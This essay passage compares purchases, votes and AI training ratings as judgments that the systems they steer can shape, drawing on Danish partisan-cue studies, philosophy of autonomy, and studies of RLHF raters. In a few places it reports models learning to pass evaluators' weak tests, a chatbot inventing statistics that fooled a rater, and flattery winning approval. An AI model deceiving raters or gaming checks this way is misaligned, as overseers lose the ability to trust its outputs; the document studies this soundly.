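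Ratings are at a disadvantage compared with repeat purchases and votes because people often give them before trying the advice. A shopper has eaten a soup before buying it again, and a voter has lived under a government for several years before deciding whether to keep it. But a user often gives a recipe a thumbs-up before cooking it, and a paid rater never cooks it. For training, then, the recipe's taste is effectively a credence quality, meaning one that buyers can't judge even after using a product. Developers could ask for ratings again a week later, though many users wouldn't reply.

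Code is the most promising case because a rater can run it immediately. But Wen's evaluators ran only a few simple tests per program, compared with about 34 in the full set, and the trained model had learned to pass simple tests like these.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two ways a check can fail. The check itself may let a false claim through, as when faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators ran. Or the person may carry it out incorrectly, as when a reader with three minutes for a long passage misses the relevant paragraph.

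Suppose a check lets through 10% of false claims and people carry it out wrongly 5% of the time. At most 15% of false claims survive one check, and if the checks fail independently, at most about 0.3% survive three. But checks don't fail independently when a model has trained against them. A model that has learned to pass two simple checks will probably pass a third, so the third adds little.

### Parties and the facts voters use to judge them

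Voters can see hospital waiting rooms for themselves, so a government can't explain away the conditions there, but nobody observes the national economy directly. Martin Bisgaard's dissertation, *Perceiving the Unobservable* (2016), examines where voters' impressions of the economy come from.

Some of the evidence people use to judge the economy comes from close to home. Bisgaard and two colleagues combined surveys of about 6,100 Danes with official records of how many people within 80 meters of each respondent's home were out of work. Unemployment among these neighbors affected how respondents saw the national economy. The study wasn't an experiment, since people choose where to live, but it compared people in the same municipality, who would have read much the same news.

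Voters also get impressions from parties. Until the spring of 2010, Denmark's center-right government did not describe the budget deficit as a problem. On May 18 it launched a package of spending cuts, the Restoration Act, and began calling the deficit the main problem to solve. In a survey already under way, the same people were interviewed five times and asked whether the size of the deficit was a problem.

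Before the announcement, supporters of the governing parties worried less about the deficit than opposition supporters did. Bisgaard and Slothuus (2018), in *Partisan Elites as Culprits?*, report that government supporters then adopted the new message while opposition supporters rejected it, and the gap between the two groups disappeared. To rule out other events as the cause, Bisgaard and Slothuus also ran an experiment that randomly assigned party messages to 417 people. A center-left coalition was in power by then, and the pattern was the same for both the deficit and unemployment.

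Whether a deficit is "a problem" is partly a matter of judgment, so the Danish government had not persuaded anyone of a false number. The deficit had been growing since the financial crisis, and the government's supporters may well have ended up with a more realistic view of it than before. But the government was also asking them to accept welfare cuts, which it justified by the need to reduce the deficit. Its supporters were therefore judging the cuts by a standard their own party had just given them.

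Facts can become too obvious for a party to reinterpret. Bisgaard used monthly surveys from 2004 to 2010 to study the financial crisis under Britain's Labour government. After the run on the bank Northern Rock in September 2007, Labour and Conservative supporters agreed much more closely about how the economy was doing, but they disagreed about whom to blame. In later experiments in Denmark and the United States, Bisgaard gave people good or bad economic news and asked who was responsible, and party loyalty again affected the answers.

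So a voter can learn from experience that times are hard, but the government's share of the blame is closer to a credence quality, because judging it requires knowing what the economy would have done under the other party. Parties are eager to tell him. Voters are harder to persuade against their own experience when its link to policy is plain. During the Danish pay dispute, Slothuus and Bisgaard found that party cues softened public employees' demands without turning them against their own interests, perhaps because a payslip is easy to interpret.

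### Raters who get help from AI

As AI answers become harder to judge, developers have a reason to give raters an AI assistant that searches for errors. The assistant then supplies the facts the rater relies on, much as the Danish government supplied its voters with a view of the deficit.

Experiments show that a lone adviser can mislead judges. *Confirmation bias* notes that judges agree more often with a more capable adviser, which makes them less accurate when the adviser argues for the wrong answer. In the experiment on COVID-19 claims, the accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs fell from 65.5% to 52.6% after they heard an adviser who disagreed with them. Those advisers had instructions to argue for one side, which a real assistant wouldn't have, so one would expect a smaller drop in practice. Still, a rater would find it hard to notice when an assistant was sincerely mistaken.

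An assistant's usefulness to a rater depends mostly on whether the two miss the same errors. Suppose a rater working alone accepts 40 of every 100 wrong answers, an assistant misses 30 of the 100, and the rater rejects anything the assistant flags. If the assistant's misses are unrelated to the rater's, about 12 wrong answers get through. If all 30 are among the 40 that fooled the rater, 30 get through, even though the assistant is just as accurate. An assistant is more likely to miss the same errors as the rater if it learned from human ratings or shares its training with the model it is checking.

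Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that human oversight can turn into a rubber stamp when people have little time and the machine supplies both the options and the default. They also doubt that developers can solve the problem by collecting fresh human data. Developers can filter out text that models wrote, but if people have already taken their opinions from chatbots, the new data will contain those opinions. The worry is reasonable, though they concede that nobody yet knows how often people hand over their judgment this way.

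Some checks don't depend on anyone's opinion. The software in Khan's experiment compared each quotation with the story letter by letter, so a persuasive debater gained nothing by misquoting. It could not detect accurate but misleading quotations, which the opponent had to point out. A complete set of tests provides the same kind of check on a program, but advice about a marriage or a career has none, because no one will learn how the alternative would have turned out.

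## When a shaped judgment still deserves to be followed

Few judgments can be checked as strictly as a quotation can be checked against its source, so firms, governments and AI developers often have to decide whether to act on judgments they helped to produce. They can't decide this from the self-produced share, because true advertisements increase that share just as lies do.

Philosophers and political theorists have proposed several tests, and three fictional people make them easier to compare. Nadia walked past posters all summer of friends drinking a bitter orange aperitif on a terrace. She tried it, and now she buys a bottle every month. Karen, like some of the Danish voters, came to support a cut in unemployment benefits when her party announced one. Tom rates answers for an AI developer. Like one of Wen's evaluators, he approved a wrong answer because he was persuaded by statistics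 that a chatbot had invented.

| Test | Nadia's taste | Karen's opinion | Tom's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arose independently of the system | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The person approved before the influence | She had no view | Fails, unless she had chosen to trust her party | Fails, because he wanted correct answers |
| The person approves afterwards | Passes | Passes | Passes until he learns about the statistics |
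| The influence was open and worked through reasons | Depends on how the posters worked | Passes if she knows she is relying on her party | Fails |

### Where a judgment began

Galbraith requires wants to originate with the person, and almost every judgment fails that test. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that our values come from the many influences in our lives. A theory of autonomy, or self-government, then has to explain which of those values deserve the importance that moral and political theories give them.

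A want can also be suspect when nobody has tried to create it. The main example in Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016) is a fable about a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only satisfying wants matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to the available options without the person intending it.

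A system can shape the judgments that steer it just by choosing what to offer. Suppose a town cancels its evening buses, and two years later a survey finds that few residents want them back. Some have bought cars, and others have stopped thinking about evenings out. The council's decision helped produce that result, even though it never campaigned against buses.

Even so, Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would dismiss such preferences entirely. Some of the residents now enjoy their evenings at home, and the council can't ignore that just because they once felt differently.

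### Approval before and after

Before the announcement, Karen would have rejected the opinion she now holds. But she may not have known how large the budget deficit was, and if her earlier opinions always overrode her later ones, nothing she learned could change her mind. Carroll and colleagues' rule of scoring an AI by people's initial preferences has the same problem.

A more useful question is whether the person, before being influenced, would have accepted being influenced in that way. Karen might say she supports a party partly so she doesn't have to study every law herself. Nadia would probably not mind that posters gave her the idea of trying a drink. Tom would object, because his job was to catch wrong answers.

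People are more likely to approve of an influence after it has changed their judgment, because it often makes them content with the change. Philosophers have tried to make approval a stricter test. Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences, or preferences about what to want. On this view, a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes is not governing himself when he lights one.

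Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, uses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman to show a problem with Dworkin's definition of self-government. A woman raised to obey her husband strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and just as strongly wants not to have such disobedient desires. By Dworkin's definition, she would govern herself better by suppressing her reluctance. But the reluctance seems more her own than the wish to be obedient, which came from her upbringing.

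Checking that someone's desires fit together doesn't solve the problem either. Christman points out that brainwashing could leave a person with perfectly coherent desires, and that she might go on to build her whole life around them.

### How the influence worked

Christman's alternative is to look at how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which in plainer words are:

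1. The person did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains why she didn't resist.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The person is still the judge, but she judges how she came to want something as well as whether she likes the result. Hypnosis fails the second condition. Karen passes if she can see that she is following her party, think about it clearly, and not mind.

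Mele reports that Christman later wanted to require rationality in the present as well as in the past. Suppose Karen accepted the cut because the government was short of money. Ten years later the budget is in surplus, but she still supports the cut out of habit. There was nothing wrong with how she formed her opinion, but her reason for it no longer applies.

Elster treated autonomy as "a mere residual", whatever remains after removing the desires that suspect processes created. Colburn objects that this can't explain what makes those processes suspect. He proposes that they are suspect when their influence is covert, meaning that the true explanation of a preference has to stay hidden from the person because it would stop being the explanation if they knew it.

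His example comes from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and at the interval people want ice cream and believe they want it for its taste. If someone tells them what happened, they may find their own reason for wanting ice cream, or they may disown the craving. Either way, the hidden frames no longer explain a desire they sincerely regard as theirs.

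An influence isn't covert just because people are unaware of it. Few people know what makes them hungry, but they would still want to eat if they found out. The idea also separates the fox from a climber with a ruined knee who sets out to enjoy gardening. The fox could not sincerely keep believing that the grapes were sour if he knew why he believed it, while the climber knows why he took up gardening and still enjoys it.

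Crisp thinks much ordinary advertising is covert too. He imagines a cosmetics brand, Pongo Peach, whose advertisements play on an unconscious desire for adventure. An advertisement that openly told adventurous people to buy this makeup would be ridiculous and wouldn't work.

Nadia might also laugh at a poster that promised her friends and a terrace if she bought the aperitif. The posters got her to try the drink, and if they did so by associating it with friends and a terrace, the influence was covert. But she has since drunk a dozen bottles, and she still buys it because she likes the bitterness, a reason she doesn't have to hide from herself.

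Tom's case is different because the chatbot gave him reasons. They were false, and his approval depended on his not knowing that. An influence can therefore work through reasons and still be covert, so checking how a judgment was shaped has to include checking whether the reasons were true.

Sales figures, vote counts and clicks do not show how people formed their judgments, but a researcher could estimate how often learning about the influence would change them. She could tell a random half of the people how the system influenced them and compare the two halves. If 100 people in each half had approved because of the influence, and 30 of them withdrew their approval in the informed half but none did in the other, about 70 of the 100 approvals would survive disclosure. The estimate would be imperfect because some people would reject a drink they enjoy out of resentment toward the advertiser,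 and some party supporters would defend their party out of loyalty.

Colburn offers the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition. If Karen's friends openly threatened to drop her unless she changed her mind, their influence would not be covert, but few people would say she had decided for herself.

Other philosophers think it is too demanding to require even that a desire arise in a proper way. *Autonomy and History* describes Mikhail Valdman's theory that a desire's origins are irrelevant, and that a desire is a person's own only if she has deliberately decided it is worth keeping and acting on. The article objects that many desires are plainly a person's own without having proper origins or any such decision behind them. This is surely right about Nadia, who has never deliberated about whether she ought to like aperitifs. Colburn's condition is easier to meet, because it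 allows most unexamined tastes and excludes only those that depend on concealment.

### Representatives who help to form opinions

These tests treat influence as a possible defect, which may be the wrong place to start in politics. The political scientist Lisa Disch argues that representatives properly help form the opinions they represent. Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022) quotes her objection that the norm of democratic responsiveness presupposes that citizens "form and fix their preferences prior to engaging with political institutions". Disch rejects this independence assumption as a standard as well as a description.

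Disch, in *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, cites research on how citizens learn, which found that political groups form and work out their interests in response to their representatives' proposals. For example, people who deliver meals for different apps may not think of themselves as a group, or have a shared opinion for a party to represent, until a party proposes sick pay for all of them.

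In the 2022 Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*, Disch says that people want both control over their representatives and creativity from them. A representative who only follows instructions will never come up with anything her voters hadn't already imagined.

Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, describes a dilemma for researchers who expect governments to respond to citizens' preferences but find that those preferences depend on context. She thinks the problem is the expectation, not the citizens. She proposes judging representation by its reflexivity, roughly how well the political system as a whole brings out objections to what representatives claim and do.

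Rulers could manufacture support and call it representation. *Constituency Deliberation* (2015) calls this the constituency paradox, in which representatives are supposed to respond to interests that they help to create. Theorists of deliberative democracy try to escape the paradox with a route test, which separates representatives who educate their constituents through communication from those who influence them in other ways.

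Disch's standard depends mainly on whether people who disagree with the benefit cut can organize and be heard, including by Karen, so nobody has to investigate how she changed her mind. Danish voters of other parties kept their views when the governing parties reversed theirs, so there were plenty of people to object. The standard is harder to meet when all the main parties agree, and a private conversation with a chatbot may not meet it at all, since nobody else is there to disagree.

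### People with no settled judgment

All of this assumes people had a judgment to influence. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times and found that their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many people seemed to be answering almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results can change sharply when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

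Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that AI developers have the same problem. They distinguish non-attitudes, preferences constructed on the spot, errors caused by the rating task, and genuine preferences. A constructed preference carries some information. One person gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

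Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone scored the same exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes and only one as a genuine preference. The 57% applies only to these inconsistent cases. When people rated nearly identical exchanges, about 80% of the pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other.

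They also report that every inconsistent score on generic content, such as a greeting, was a non-attitude. This follows largely from their definition, which counts an inconsistent score as a non-attitude when the content gives people nothing to have a preference about.

Wording also affects judgments. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. For pairs of equivalent requests, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

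Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests, because the consistent raters tended to judge requests more harmful. Part of that tendency could be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 will look consistent whether or not they have thought about it.

People with no existing preference on a question may still have values that bear on it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. A nurse may have no opinion on how long unemployment benefits should last but care a great deal about fairness. A campaign that led her to support an unfair rule would go against that value, even though she had no preference about benefits for it to override.

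For this and other reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as being a good assistant, and they want the people affected to agree on those standards. Inventing statistics would break the standard for an assistant even if Tom had been delighted with the answer. But the systems that have to meet the standards can also influence people's opinions about those standards.

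### Choices that people defended after a swap

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty workers on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one in each pair. After four of these choices, the next page labeled the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Raters noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

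Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps. In later studies with moral and political opinions, they noticed between a third and a half of them. So people seem to keep better track of opinions they care about than of which chatbot answer they preferred a moment ago.

One rater chose an answer that explained why the name Lucifer came to mean the morning star. The page then replaced it with an answer that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised the replacement for giving specific and accurate information.

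Raters missed 91% of the swaps, but they may still have had a preference in some of those cases. In 69 of the 200 explanations, people hadn't reported the swap but gave reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen. In 42, they took their reasons from the substitute, and in 71 they wrote something too vague to match with either. Wu used AI models to sort the explanations, with some manual checking.

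The experiment also made swaps easier to miss than in ordinary rating work, because the second page showed only one answer. In ordinary training, the developer would record the original click before any swap could affect it, so the result is better evidence that raters' preferences are weak than that the recorded ratings are wrong. But a false belief about one's own choice can influence later judgments. Wu cites experiments in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote.

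AI models are not much better as judges. When Wu falsely told 15 of them that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost always corrected the false claim. But when Wu described their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its answer about 91% of the time.

Influencing raters who had no preference can still override the judgment of raters who did, because all their ratings count in the same total. Suppose 1,000 people compare answers A and B. Of the 400 who have a real preference, 220 prefer B and 180 prefer A. The other 600 pick at random, 300 each way, so B wins by 520 to 480. Then training gives A a more confident tone, which has no effect on the 400 but leads 360 of the 600 to pick A. Now A wins by 540 to 460. The self-produced share of A's approval is only 60/540, or 11%, but it is enough to defeat the answer favored by most of the people with a real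 preference.

The closest comparisons can also matter most in training. Wu trained reward models on ratings with 30% of the labels reversed. The models could still largely tell good answers from bad when the reversed labels came from the clearest comparisons, but they nearly lost that ability when the labels came from the closest ones.

### Ratings as extension, evidence and authority

Whether it matters that a rater had no settled view depends on what the rating is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. They may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time for, provide independent evidence, or have the authority to decide.

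InstructGPT is an example of extension, since OpenAI chose labelers partly for their agreement with its researchers. For its early assistant, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and Coyne classifies the crowdworkers' ratings as evidence. Ratings have authority when they count because of who gave them, as a legislature's votes do.

If Tom stands in for the developer's researchers and they would have caught the false statistics, his approval is a mistake, and they can overrule him. But if the statistics would have fooled them too, he has judged as they would have, and they have no reason to correct him until someone checks the facts.

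A misled rating is also an error if it is meant as evidence of whether an answer is correct. Adding evaluators makes a majority more reliable only if each one is right more often than wrong. In one of Wen's experiments, evaluators rejected 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% after it. If 101 evaluators judged each wrong answer independently at those rates, the majority would reject about 97% of wrong answers before training but only about 0.1% afterwards.

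If Tom belonged to a group with the authority to decide, misleading him would also wrong him, just as a forged report wrongs the legislators who vote on it. A clerk who discovered the forgery would have to give them the correct report and let them vote again, rather than change their votes to what he thought they would have been. Similarly, a developer that quietly deleted the ratings of misled raters would take the decision away from the people who were supposed to make it.

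Coyne doubts that a single rater has this kind of authority. He suggests that raters acquire it only as part of a random or representative group, and only if the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Tom is a paid worker judging facts, so his rating is evidence, and the developer should treat it as a mistake. Coyne thinks authority suits disputed questions better, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. He leaves open whether confusion between these roles helps explain sycophancy.

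A user who rates a chatbot's advice about her own café is in a different position, because she relied on that advice. If the chatbot misled her about the rent, it wronged her, even if no one trains a model on her rating.

A rater's lack of a settled view beforehand is a defect if the rating is supposed to show what people already prefer, but it need not be if the rating has authority, as a jury's verdict does. Courts prefer jurors who arrive without an opinion on the case and form one after hearing both sides. Raters could form their views the same way, but someone would have to present the other side to them.

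Coyne also warns that developers who choose and instruct raters to match their own views should not present the ratings as the judgment of independent experts or the public. He calls the danger responsibility laundering, because such a claim makes the developer seem less responsible for what the model does. A company would be doing something similar if it defended a flattering chatbot by pointing to approval that the flattery had won from users.

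### Reading purchases and votes

Coyne's distinction also helps with purchases and votes, though he applies it only to AI training. A vote has authority over who governs. Officials count Karen's vote without checking whether she formed her opinions herself. If her party lied to her about the benefit cut, it wronged her, but her vote still counts, and she has to wait until the next election to vote differently.

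Winning parties often also cite votes as evidence of what people want, and Schumpeter's doubt applies to that claim. When a party cites Karen's support for the cut, it is citing a view that its own announcement helped create.

Purchases can also be read either as an exercise of authority or as evidence of what benefits the buyer. Nadia has authority over her own money, so she doesn't have to justify the aperitif to anybody, and a seller who lied to her about it would owe her a refund. Hutt's defense of consumers' sovereignty mostly relied on this kind of authority. Economists who infer that she is better off because she bought the bottle are treating the purchase as evidence, and Galbraith attacked that inference. Ruan proposes a compromise in which prices and purchases remain useful but partial signals of value. Nadia's twelfth bottle is better evidence than her first, because by then she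 knew what it tasted like.

A purchase also decides less for other people than a vote does. Nadia's taste for aperitifs mostly affects Nadia, while Karen's vote may help to cut the benefits of people who never changed their minds. That is a reason to make sure she hears from them before she votes, but not to count her vote for less, since a party may have helped shape their votes too.
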